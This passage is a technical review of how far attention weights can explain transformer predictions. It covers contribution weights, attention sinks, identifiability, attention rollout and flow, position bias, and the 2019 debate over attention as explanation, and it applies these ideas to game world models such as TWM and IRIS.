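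The bound applies to one head, one attending position and one input. Another head may give the same token a large weight, or an earlier layer may have copied its information to another position. The weight may also be low only because of what the token currently contains. For example, a head might give a reward of 0 a weight of 0.01 and a reward of 1 a weight of 0.5. Until the player scores, the map shows almost no attention to rewards. The model's prediction still depends on rewards, because a reward of 1 in the same place would change it.

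A small contribution can still be important, because later layers may respond to some directions and not to others. In the worked example, if the predicted reward depends only on the second entry of the output, the action determines it entirely and the state's contribution of 0.6 has no effect.

### Measures that include the value vector

In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a norm-based analysis, which replaces the weight α_ij with the size of the contribution, α_ij‖y_j‖. For the three tokens above, it gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05. It accounts for a vector's length but ignores its direction, as Cunningham and Cirone (2026) point out in *Contribution Weights*. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel, but a norm-based map would show both as important. In the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone found that the cosine of the angle between a token's transformed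 vector and the output averaged about 0.01, so vectors that reinforce the output are about as common as vectors that oppose it.

Their own measure, the contribution weight, is the share of the output that a token supplies in the output's own direction:

c_ij = (o_i · α_ij y_j) / ‖o_i‖² = α_ij × (‖y_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, y_j)

The contribution weights at a position add up to 1, like attention weights, but a token whose contribution points against the output has a negative weight. In the worked example, the weights are 0.76 for the state, 0.18 for the action and 0.06 for the reward. If the reward's vector were (−1, 0) instead, the output would shrink to (0.1, 0.3) and the contribution weights would be 0.6, 0.9 and −0.5. A norm-based analysis would give the same result for a reward vector of (1, 0). In a layer with several heads, Cunningham and Cirone compare each contribution with the layer's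 combined output, so a head that adds little to that output also gets little weight.

The researchers tested contribution weights by removing tokens from four language models with seven or eight billion parameters each, without retraining. For each head, they scored every token by its average contribution to later positions. They then set the transformed vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. If a measure is good, removing the tokens it scores highest should do a lot of damage, and removing those it scores lowest should do little. Contribution weights did best on both tests, on mathematics problems and on web text, and raw attention weights did worst. Multiplying by vector length helped, and including direction helped most. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, ranking tokens by contribution weight also let the researchers remove more of them before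 accuracy fell on question-answering and reasoning tasks.

The results are less clear-cut for the first token and others with nearly the same direction, which Cunningham and Cirone protected from removal in the main tests. Without this protection, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse at once. By the test's own criterion, attention had picked out the tokens whose removal did the most damage, though they count the result against attention weights because these tokens carry no meaning. The main results therefore show that contribution weights are better at ranking tokens with meaningful content, which is the ranking readers of attention maps usually want.

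Attention weights have some value by this standard. Among tokens other than the first, the weight alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights in LLaMA-3.1-8B, and weight and direction together explained 83%. For the first token, the weight explained only 8%. Attention weight had a mild negative correlation with relative vector length (−0.29 on a logarithmic scale), so tokens with high weights tended to have shorter vectors.

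One could compute either measure for TWM from the trained network and a single pass through the input. The result would show whether the two high rewards in the Assault map supplied long or short vectors, a difference that attention rollout ignores. A large contribution would still not prove that TWM relied on those rewards, for the reasons given above.

### Attention sinks

The gap between weight and contribution is widest for attention sinks, tokens that receive much attention but contribute little information. In language models, the usual sink is the first token. Cunningham and Cirone report that, averaged over layers, heads and positions, the first token in LLaMA-3.1-8B received 71% of the attention weight but had a contribution weight of only 14%. In a smaller, one-billion-parameter model of the same family, the figures were 63% and 24%.

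The softmax encourages sinks because it makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose a head retrieves the moment when the agent picked up a key. Before the agent has found the key, the head has nothing to retrieve but must still distribute its full weight. If it spreads the weight evenly, it adds an average of irrelevant vectors to the current position. Training can avoid this by giving one token a key vector that matches most queries and a short value vector. A head can then put its weight on that token and add almost nothing. This takes only a moderate difference in scores. With 47 tokens, a score about 6 higher than all the others is enough to give one token 90% of the weight.

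The first token suits the role of attention sink because the causal mask lets every later position attend to it. *StableMask* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models also give excessive weight to punctuation marks and other tokens with little meaning. The effect is strongest near the beginning of a sequence. Later positions can attend to more tokens, and even a tiny weight on each leaves less for the sink.

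Researchers studying the causes of sinks have moved from treating them as inert storage to asking what they do. Earlier explanations, as Cunningham and Cirone summarise them, held that sinks have short value vectors, act as a kind of constant term, switch heads off or slow the mixing of information between tokens. Cunningham and Cirone add that the direction of the vector matters. They measured an average cosine of about −0.2 between the first token's transformed vector and those of other tokens, compared with about 0.2 among the other tokens. They think the sink cancels the drift that builds up when a head gives many irrelevant tokens a small weight each.

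If that is right, a head should have its smallest output when it gives the sink most of the weight but not all of it. Let α be the sink's weight, s the length of its vector, κ the length of the weighted average of the other vectors, and γ the dot product of the two. The output then has squared length

α²s² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²

With s = 0.5, κ = 1 and γ = −0.2, the output has length 0.5 when the sink receives all the attention weight, but only 0.36 when the sink receives 73%. Cunningham and Cirone found the same pattern in an attention head of LLaMA-3.1-8B.

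In another test, again without retraining, shrinking the first token's value vector in the layers with sinks made the model's predictions steadily worse. This is good evidence that the model relies on the sink's vector, and therefore that sinks are not simply inert. It is weaker evidence for the drift explanation, because a network trained with a constant term will usually do worse without it, whatever the term's purpose.

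Designers can also try to remove the need for sinks. Some add extra tokens only to absorb attention. Yin and colleagues instead changed the causal mask. Their method gives the blocked positions artificial scores, includes these in the softmax total and then sets the blocked weights back to zero, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than 1. This requires no extra parameters. Attention to the first token and to punctuation fell in their language models, which had up to 1.4 billion parameters.

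Sinks could explain some of the attention to rewards in TWM. In Freeway, the past rewards are probably all zero, so they would supply nearly the same vector every time, as a sink does. A head with nothing to retrieve during a collision might put its weight on them. The two high rewards in the Assault map fit this explanation less well, because high rewards are occasional and a sink should be available at every step. One could test this explanation in Freeway by measuring the lengths of the transformed vectors at the reward tokens and checking whether the same heads attend to those tokens in unrelated situations.

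### Heads that switch off in a navigation agent

*ReLIC* (Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) shows what attention heads do when they don't need to attend to anything. It uses reinforcement learning to train a transformer policy for a simulated robot, which has to find one small object after another in an unfamiliar house. The policy can look back over as many as 64,000 steps to recall where things are. Each step gives one token, which combines the camera image, the robot's movement and the object it should find. Successive images are very similar, so most tokens are of no use for the current decision.

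Elawady and colleagues added Sink-KV, a learned key vector and value vector in each attention layer that belong to no input token. These vectors make up less than 0.05% of the policy's 4.5 million parameters. In the main experiments, the value vector is instead fixed at zero, so a head that puts all its weight on the sink outputs zero. If the sink gets a weight of 0.9, the input tokens share the remaining 0.1.

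The simplest variant also fixes the key at zero, so that the sink's score is always 0. Its exponential is 1, and the weight of input token j becomes

exp(score_j) / (1 + Σ_k exp(score_k))

An ordinary softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it gives three equally poor matches the same weights as three equally good ones. Three tokens with scores of −3 would each get 0.33. With the extra 1 in the denominator, each gets 0.04, for a total of 0.13.

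In the trained policy, Elawady and colleagues found heads that attended to the current episode, heads that attended to earlier episodes, heads that attended to the same tokens regardless of the episode, and heads that attended to no input tokens. One head put all its weight on the sink during the first episode in a house and shifted to the input tokens in later episodes. This would make sense for a head that retrieves information from earlier episodes, since the first episode has none before it. An ordinary softmax would have forced this head to attend to input tokens during the first episode too, and a map of its weights could have wrongly suggested that those tokens were useful.

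The artificial sink also helped the agent learn. In a smaller set of houses, the policy with Sink-KV found the object in 90% of episodes after 200 million training steps. A policy without an added sink reached less than 40% after the same number of steps and 64% after 300 million. Adding an ordinary learned token to the start of the input worked less well than Sink-KV. Training was unstable, and success was 40% after 200 million steps and 80% after 300 million. Each policy was trained separately, so the comparison is about learning, not what one trained policy relies on. Sink-KV mattered less in a simple grid world without images, which fits the idea that the benefit comes from ignoring many similar images.

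### Different weights with the same output

Even when every token has a long value vector, the weights may not be the only ones that would produce the head's output. Suppose a head attends to four tokens with these transformed value vectors:

- current state: (1, 0)
- previous state: (−1, 0)
- latest reward: (0, 1)
- earlier reward: (0, −1)

Weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 give an output of (0.2, 0.2), and so do weights of 0.25, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.25. The weights only need to sum to 1 and put 0.2 more on the current state than on the previous one, and 0.2 more on the latest reward than on the earlier one. The two rewards together could therefore get anywhere between 20% and 80% of the attention without changing the vector the next layer receives.

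Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this must happen whenever a head attends to enough tokens. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, given the value vectors. Let n be the number of attended tokens and d the length of a value vector, which is usually the head size. The proof has three steps:

1. The output has at most d independent entries, because the value vectors span at most d dimensions. If n is larger than d, there are changes to the n weights that leave the output as it is. These changes form a space of at least n − d dimensions.
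2. The new weights must also add up to 1, so the changes must add up to 0. This is one more condition, which leaves at least n − d − 1 dimensions.
3. No weight may become negative. A softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough change in any of the remaining directions is allowed.

Whenever n is at least d + 2, infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same output. How much the weights can change depends on the input. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the other weights are close to zero and can barely decrease, so the alternatives may all be close to the original.

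Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that the value vectors cancel. They call the remainder, which is the part that affects the output, effective attention. In the example with four tokens, it is 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, whichever of the possible sets of weights one starts with. These numbers reproduce the output, but they can't be read as shares because some are negative and they add up to 0. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that keeps the result a probability distribution.

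Brunner and colleagues compared effective and ordinary attention in BERT, a language model with a head size of 64. The two were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as texts grew longer, up to the maximum of 128. In the middle layers, ordinary attention peaked at the tokens that mark the end of a passage, but effective attention did not. Reading ordinary attention as a sign of importance would therefore credit these markers with a role in the output that they did not have.

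The proof guarantees that other weights would give the same output, but not that the head could produce them, since a head has to compute its weights from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore argues that the length of the key vectors matters too. If the keys are fixed and have length 64, changing the query can produce only a family of weights with at most 64 dimensions. Keeping the output fixed imposes up to 64 conditions, so that family may contain no alternative. Researchers have also constructed alternative weights for text models that barely change the prediction, as Mondal and Jagtap (2026) recount in *In Transformer We Trust*.

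For the game models, the result depends on context length. IRIS reads up to 340 tokens. A configuration file on Hugging Face lists a vector length of 256, split equally among 4 heads, so each head has size 64. At the last position, the weights can therefore change in at least 340 − 64 − 1 = 275 independent directions without affecting the head's output. The theorem already applies when IRIS predicts the reward of the fourth time step, because the action token there can attend to 68 tokens.

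TWM has the same head size but only 47 tokens in its window, fewer than the 66 the theorem requires. Any stored vectors that Transformer-XL reuses from earlier windows also count as attended tokens, so the theorem would apply if at least 19 of them (just over six time steps) were visible.

Even in a short window, however, the weights may not be unique, because the value vectors may span fewer dimensions than they could. In TWM's first layer, for example, Transformer-XL adds no position information to the tokens themselves, so if all 15 past rewards in a Freeway window are zero, their value vectors are identical. Moving weight from one of these rewards to another leaves the head's output unchanged, so only their total weight matters. A bright spot in a first-layer map could move from the reward three steps ago to the reward ten steps ago without changing the output.

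## Following attention through several layers

In the first layer of TWM, a weight on a reward position applies to the reward alone, but in later layers the position also holds information from other tokens. Suppose that in the first layer, the position of a past reward gives a weight of 0.6 to the state before it, 0.3 to the action and 0.1 to itself. If the old vector and the update count equally in the residual connection, the position would then hold 55% reward, 30% state and 15% action. A second-layer head that gives this position a weight of 0.8 would therefore give the reward itself only 0.44.

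Information about the reward can also move to other positions. The next state comes after the reward, so its position can attend to the reward in the first layer and copy it. A second-layer head can then get the reward from the state position while giving the reward position almost no weight. A deep layer's attention map can therefore overstate or understate how much attention the reward gets.

The causal mask lets information move only from earlier tokens to later ones. Unless the model reuses vectors from earlier windows, the oldest token in a window attends only to itself, so its position holds no information from the other tokens. The position of the current action, where TWM makes its predictions, may hold information from all 47 tokens.

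### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input tokens. Both start from the residual connection. If one ignores everything except attention weights, a layer turns the vectors V into V + AV = (A + I)V, where A is the attention matrix averaged over heads and I is the identity matrix, which leaves each position as it was. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again:

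R = (A + I)/2

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices over the L layers:

P = R_L R_{L−1} ⋯ R_1

The entry in row i and column j estimates how much of the vector at position i came from input token j. The matrix product adds up all the paths between the two. If the prediction position gives a weight of 0.4 to a state position, and that state position gave a weight of 0.5 to a reward in an earlier layer, this path contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the reward's total.

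Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the path in this example carries 0.4. Paths that share a pipe must also share its capacity, so one can't simply add them up, and an algorithm has to find the largest total flow. According to Abnar and Zuidema, this takes on the order of d²n⁴ steps for d layers and n tokens, compared with dn² for rollout. With TWM's 10 layers and 47 tokens, that is about 490 million steps compared with 22,000.

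They tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that reads the beginning of a sentence and predicts whether the verb should be singular or plural. Without retraining it, they replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They also computed gradients, which measure how fast the prediction changes when an input token's vector changes slightly. The table gives the average rank correlation of each attention measure with the probability changes and with the gradients.

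| Yardstick | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | Rollout, all layers | Flow, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Rollout and flow did much better than last-layer attention at predicting the effect of replacing a word. But the raw attention weights of the first layer, where each position still holds only its own word, did almost as well as rollout. On a second model, which classifies sentence sentiment, no method had a correlation with gradients above 0.14.

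The attribution methods that attention maps are compared against are imperfect too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs, cites a comparison of six such methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods disagree partly because they replace missing inputs with different values. For example, one could remove a past reward in TWM by setting it to 0, but in Freeway the past rewards are probably 0 already, so this would change nothing even if the model relied on them.

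### What rollout and flow leave out

Both methods use only attention weights. They ignore value vectors, so an attention sink can get a large share of the rollout even though it adds little. They also ignore the feed-forward networks, which can amplify or erase the information at a position.

Averaging over heads discards the differences between them. Suppose one head gives the latest reward a weight of 0.8 but contributes almost nothing to the layer's output, while three others give it no weight and contribute a lot. The average weight is 0.2, which describes neither the first head nor the layer's output. Abnar and Zuidema note that one can analyse heads separately, but they averaged them for simplicity.

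Rollout also makes the less obvious assumption that once information has mixed, later layers pass it on in the same proportions. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) compares repeated mixing in a network to stirring dollops of paint until they become a single colour. Rollout treats the information at every position as mixed in this way, but a trained transformer can often separate it again, because the next layer's value matrix may pass on the part of a vector that encodes the reward and drop the part that encodes the state. In the example at the start, the second-layer head could pass on the reward alone or the state alone, and rollout would give the same shares in both cases.

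A low rollout share, unlike a low weight in a single head, does not limit how much a token can contribute. Even if the share is 1%, later layers may amplify that 1% more than the rest.

### Why the first token wins

The sentence model had no causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that such a mask biases both rollout and flow towards the first tokens of the sequence. They advise first normalising for the "receptive field of attention", which is roughly how many positions can attend to each token, but they give no formula.

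Three tokens are enough to show the problem. Suppose every head in every layer spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it may attend to. The first position then gives itself a weight of 1, the second gives 1/2 to each of two tokens, and the third gives 1/3 to each of three. After adding the residual connection and halving, rollout gives these shares for the last position:

| Layers | First token | Second token | Last token |
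|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The first token ends up with nine tenths of the total, although no head attends to it more than to other tokens. After two layers, its share is 0.32, which has three parts. The last position takes 0.17 directly from the first position in the second layer. It also keeps two thirds of its own vector, which already included 0.17 from the first token, and this adds 0.11. The remaining 0.04 arrives through the second position. The first position can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there, and each further layer shifts the total towards the first token.

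The same calculation for a model of TWM's size, with 47 tokens and 10 layers, gives the oldest state 54%, the oldest action 14%, the oldest reward 7% and the latest reward about 0.03%. An uncorrected rollout map of this model would show the oldest reward more than 250 times as bright as the latest one, although attention is uniform in every layer.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the first token wins in general, even if attention is not uniform. Their theorem concerns a network that consists only of attention layers with a causal mask and has no residual connections. If the query and key matrices stay bounded, and so do the products of the value matrices, then as the number of layers t grows, the first token's share at every position approaches 1. The share of any later token j is at most

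C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

for some constants C and ε between 0 and 1. Since every allowed token gets some weight, each position passes at least a small fraction ε to the first token in every layer, and none of it comes back. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows the process but doesn't stop it. If the model instead lets all tokens attend to the first K tokens, including those K tokens themselves, the total converges on this group.

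The theorem describes the limit as the number of layers grows, and ten layers may be far from it. If the scores in a head differ by at most M, no weight among n tokens is smaller than 1/(n·e^M). With n = 47 and M = 5, this bound is about 0.00014. The theorem's argument then guarantees the first token only about 0.14% of the attention after ten layers, less than the 2% it would get from one layer of uniform attention. Heads with sharp preferences can therefore keep attention on recent tokens in a network of this depth. Wu and colleagues also found that position encodings that favour nearby tokens work against the mask's bias toward early tokens.

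### How much of a vector a layer replaces

Real language models with dozens of layers do not collapse onto the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain this by the residual connection, which Lee likewise describes as a way to slow down mixing by reinforcing each token with its own vector. They replace the fixed half in rollout with a share λ for each layer:

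R = (1 − λ)I + λA

With λ = 1 this is the network of Wu and colleagues, and with λ = 1/2 it is ordinary rollout. Herasimchyk and colleagues proved, under similar assumptions, that the outcome depends on the sum of λ over all layers. All the weight goes to the first token if the sum is infinite, but every token keeps some weight at its own position if it is finite. The sum is infinite for any fixed positive λ, so ordinary rollout collapses onto the first token if the network is deep enough. The theorem does not show that the sum is finite in real models, which in any case have finitely many layers.

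In the three-token example, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 changes the shares after ten layers from 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.30, 0.19 and 0.50. The profile is now U-shaped because the mask raises the shares of early tokens and the residual connection raises the share of the most recent one.

One can measure λ in a trained network from a single pass. Herasimchyk and colleagues use

λ = (‖new‖ + ‖update‖ − ‖old‖) / (2‖new‖)

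where the three lengths are those of the vectors after attention, of the attention update and of the vectors before it, each taken over all positions together. If the update is a tenth as long as the old vectors and at right angles to them, λ is about 0.05. Ordinary rollout would overestimate the mixing in such a layer tenfold.

They tested the theory on ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and three collections of text. For each model, they predicted the average influence of each of 256 positions on the next word and compared this profile with gradients. They measured the distance between two profiles as the average fraction of the text's length that influence must be moved to turn one into the other.

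| Share of attention in each layer | Distance from gradients | Distance from blanked-out tokens |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, no residual connection | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| λ = 1/2, ordinary rollout | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| λ measured in each layer | 0.09 | 0.10 |

For the last column, Herasimchyk and colleagues set each token's input vector to zero in turn, without retraining, and recorded the change in the predicted word's score. The two yardsticks differ by 0.06 on average, so the measured version's remaining error is not much larger than that difference. With texts of 2,048 tokens, the measured version was still the closest for every model, but its lead over ordinary rollout shrank to 0.01 or 0.02 in two of the smaller models.

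They also tested the theory by using it to predict whether the influence of the earliest and latest tokens would rise or fall when they multiplied the output of every attention layer in six models by 0.8 or 1.2. All 24 measured changes went in the predicted direction, though four were too small to distinguish from zero. This is good evidence that the balance between attention and the residual connection affects which positions influence the prediction.

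However, the experiments concern averages over about a thousand texts. In half of the models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the tokens' content from the attention scores, leaving only the mask and a distance penalty, and the predicted profile was still within 0.02 to 0.19 of the gradients. A method that works without the tokens' content can't identify which token mattered in one text. The result also suggests that an averaged map may mostly reflect a model's architecture. In TWM this can't be the whole explanation, because its averaged maps differ between games although the architecture is the same.

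In the language models, early tokens do have more influence than those in the middle, as the theory predicts. Abnar and Zuidema treat the preference for early tokens as a bias to remove, but a correction that makes all positions equal also removes this difference in influence.

### The modified rollout for TWM

Robine and colleagues write that they modified rollout "slightly" to take the causal mask into account, but neither the paper nor the instructions accompanying their code explain how. By contrast, *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025), which adapts rollout to models that process video and text, describes its changes, such as weighting each head by how strongly it attends to the video.

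Reasonable corrections can give very different maps. One correction divides the weight on each token, in every layer, by the number of positions that can attend to it, and then rescales the rows to add up to 1. In the three-token example with uniform attention, this changes the shares after ten layers from 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.77, 0.16 and 0.08. The first token still has the largest share, even though no head gives it more weight than the other tokens it can attend to.

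Another option is to divide the finished rollout by the rollout of uniform attention. Uniform attention then gives 1 for every token, as it should. But the last token's baseline is tiny (0.017 before rounding), so dividing by it magnifies small differences. If a trained model had shares of 0.80, 0.08 and 0.12, the corrected values would be about 0.9, 1.0 and 6.9, and the last token would dominate the map instead of the first.

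If the correction was weak, the mask lowered the shares of recent tokens, so their high shares in the Assault map are good evidence that TWM's heads prefer them. If Robine and colleagues divided by the uniform rollout, the correction could have created much of the pattern, because it would have divided the oldest state's share by 0.54 and the current action's by 0.0012.

Fixing λ at 0.5 is a further source of error if the published maps were computed that way. After ten layers of uniform attention with λ = 0.5, only 0.1% of the current action's weight remains on its own position, while 54% is on the oldest state. With λ = 0.1, these shares are 36% and about 4%. The published maps don't show which value is closer to the truth for TWM, but one pass through the trained network would be enough to measure λ.

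Comparisons between neighbouring tokens are much safer. Away from the two ends of the window, either correction changes only gradually from one token to the next. If the two high rewards in the Assault map lie in this middle part, their position cannot explain why they stand out from the rewards just before and after them. The same goes for the low attention to earlier actions, since each action sits between a state and a reward. These contrasts probably reflect real differences in attention weights, though including the value vectors may make them disappear.

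### When a corrected rollout is informative

A corrected rollout is most useful for claims about positions on average, such as how many steps back a world model looks in Pong. Herasimchyk and colleagues tested this kind of claim, but only in language models. A researcher who makes such a claim about a game model should measure λ in each layer and show the rollout of uniform attention alongside the map, so that readers can see how much of the profile comes from the mask.

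For claims about content, it helps to keep the position fixed. One could collect many windows from Assault and compare the rollout share of the reward four steps back when that reward is high and when it is zero. The mask affects both groups equally, so no correction is needed. If high rewards consistently get larger shares, the model's attention responds to the size of the reward, which can't be established from a single map.

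The product can also use better quantities than raw attention weights. For five of their ten models, Herasimchyk and colleagues used a measure that includes the value vectors and combines the heads before computing sizes, so that contributions within a layer can cancel. Abnar and Zuidema suggested using effective attention, which leaves out the part of the weights that doesn't affect a head's output. With either change, the product still assumes that every later layer passes on a mixture in fixed proportions.

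Whether that assumption is harmless depends on the trained network. If rollout shares in TWM correctly predicted the effects of changing a few dozen reward tokens, researchers could use rollout to screen thousands of other windows from the same model with little compute. A good result in Assault would not justify using rollout for Freeway, because the Freeway network is trained separately and may mix its tokens differently.

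## Experiments that test attention as an explanation

Most controlled tests of attention maps use models that read text. Jain and Wallace (2019) began the debate with *Attention is not Explanation*, which argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. In their main model, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive.

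### Correlations and alternative weights

To test the first property, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with how much the prediction changed when they left out each word in turn, without retraining the model. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of word pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average correlation with attention ranged across tasks from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for left-out words. A correlation of 0.4 means that two measures agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Gradients and left-out words usually agreed better with each other than with attention.

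Jain and Wallace then replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately. The correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. The texts were the same, so irrelevant words alone can't explain the low figures for the recurrent network. A more likely cause is that each of the recurrent network's vectors may contain information about the whole text, so a high weight at the position of "waste" isn't necessarily a high weight on the word itself.

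For the second property, they kept the word vectors fixed and searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights highlight "waste", but an alternative set highlights "was" and gives the same prediction. For many texts, they found alternatives that barely overlapped with the original weights. Randomly shuffling the weights also often made little difference to the prediction.

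A yes-or-no task makes such alternatives easy to find. The average film review in the data has 179 words, and so 179 attention weights. The new weights must add up to 1 and preserve one number, the score for "positive", so they can change in 177 independent directions. The identifiability proof discussed earlier sets a much stricter condition, because it holds a head's whole output vector fixed.

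The alternative weights show that different attention maps can produce the same prediction, but not that the model ignored "waste". Similarly, someone who gets 7 by adding 3 and 4 has used the 3, even though 5 + 2 gives the same answer. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the attention layer itself might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

### Removing the items with the highest weights

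Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank how important the vectors entering the attention layer are to the model's decision, whatever words those vectors describe. Their models sorted texts into five or ten classes. Without retraining the models, they set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and checked whether the decision changed.

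Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. When the random item had more effect, the two weights tended to be close. But in one group of models, which attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of the test texts.

Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the model's decision changed. They compared this order with a random order and with an order by gradient, which is how fast the score of the chosen class changes with each attention weight. The attention order often worked better than the random order but much worse than the gradient order. In 10 of 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional network before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order in more than half of the texts. In all 16, the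 texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

Models without such a network changed their decision after far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. Convolutional networks, which mix only neighbouring words, fell in between. Attention weights are therefore less informative when the model mixes words more before the attention layer.

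The earlier formula for deleting a token explains part of this, because the change in the output is proportional to the distance between the output and the token's vector. If a recurrent network gives every token nearly the same vector, this distance is close to zero, and deleting even a token with a weight of 0.5 changes almost nothing. Mohankumar and colleagues found in 2020 that the vectors in such networks are very similar. When they trained models to keep the vectors different, deleting highly weighted tokens changed decisions more easily.

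### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text and independently of the layers that compute them. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that take the whole model into account.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained models whose attention weights were always uniform. On two news datasets, these did almost as well as models with learned attention, with F1 scores of 0.960 against 0.964 and 0.934 against 0.942. (The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) If a task doesn't need learned attention, shuffling the weights is expected to leave the prediction unchanged, so they dropped these two datasets from their later tests. The result is also a warning for anyone reading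 attention maps, because a model can produce a map that looks informative even when it could do without learned attention.

Next, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point. On short film-review sentences, the eight models had similar attention weights. On hospital records without a diabetes diagnosis, the weights differed a lot between models. This made the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found on those records less remarkable.

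In their third test, they trained a simpler network that processes each word separately, with the attention weights supplied as fixed weights. If the attention weights were arbitrary, they should have worked no better than uniform ones. The attention weights worked better on all four datasets, and also better than weights the simpler network learned itself.

Finally, they trained an adversary, a complete model rewarded for matching the original model's predictions while attending differently:

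loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

A larger λ puts more emphasis on making the attention differ from the original model's. Jain and Wallace searched for different weights separately for each text, but this method requires one attention mechanism that works for all texts. Adversaries with clearly different weights classified as well as the original models. But the simple network usually did poorly when guided by their weights, as the last row shows.

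| Model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
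| Simple, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The results from the simple network are good evidence that learned attention tends to pick out informative words. They are weaker evidence that the recurrent model relies on those words, because a word can be informative for the task without affecting the model's prediction. The adversaries confirm part of the original criticism, since two trained models can make nearly the same predictions with clearly different maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that researchers should therefore hesitate to treat a map as the one faithful account of a prediction. They also hold that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, and that attention can still offer a plausible explanation.

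### From recurrent networks to transformers

The models in this debate had one attention layer on top of a network that had already mixed information between words, whereas a transformer uses attention to do the mixing. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out this difference and add that text classification may be a poor test case. Uniform attention weights make machine translation much worse, while random weights hardly affect text classification. The 2019 experiments found many alternative weights that barely changed the predictions, but they may therefore understate how much attention matters in a transformer.

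The problem of mixed vectors also applies to transformers, because from the second layer on, each position may contain information about many tokens. This fits Abnar and Zuidema's earlier result that first-layer attention predicted the effect of replacing a word much better than last-layer attention did.

How the model computes its attention scores seems to matter less. Most of the 2019 models used a small network rather than the dot product of a query and a key, but Jain and Wallace also tried the dot product and got similar results.

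A transformer with several attention heads per layer may send the same information through more than one head, so the effect of removing one can depend on the others. The 2019 experiments could not address this because a model with one attention layer has only one map.

### The case for attribution methods

Bastings and Filippova argue that researchers had been using attention for a purpose that other tools serve better. Most papers in the debate were about which input words mattered most for a prediction, and their implied reader was a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input-attribution methods, also called saliency methods, address this question directly. They cover the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step of it. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use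 the gradients themselves.

Gradient, propagation and occlusion methods can all explain a model's output without using attention. Propagation methods start from the output and divide it among the inputs layer by layer, while occlusion methods erase an input and record the change. Saving computation is a weak reason to use attention instead, because a gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

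Even in machine translation, where attention maps first became popular, Shuoyang Ding, Xu and Koehn found in 2019 that attribution methods matched words with their translations better than attention did.

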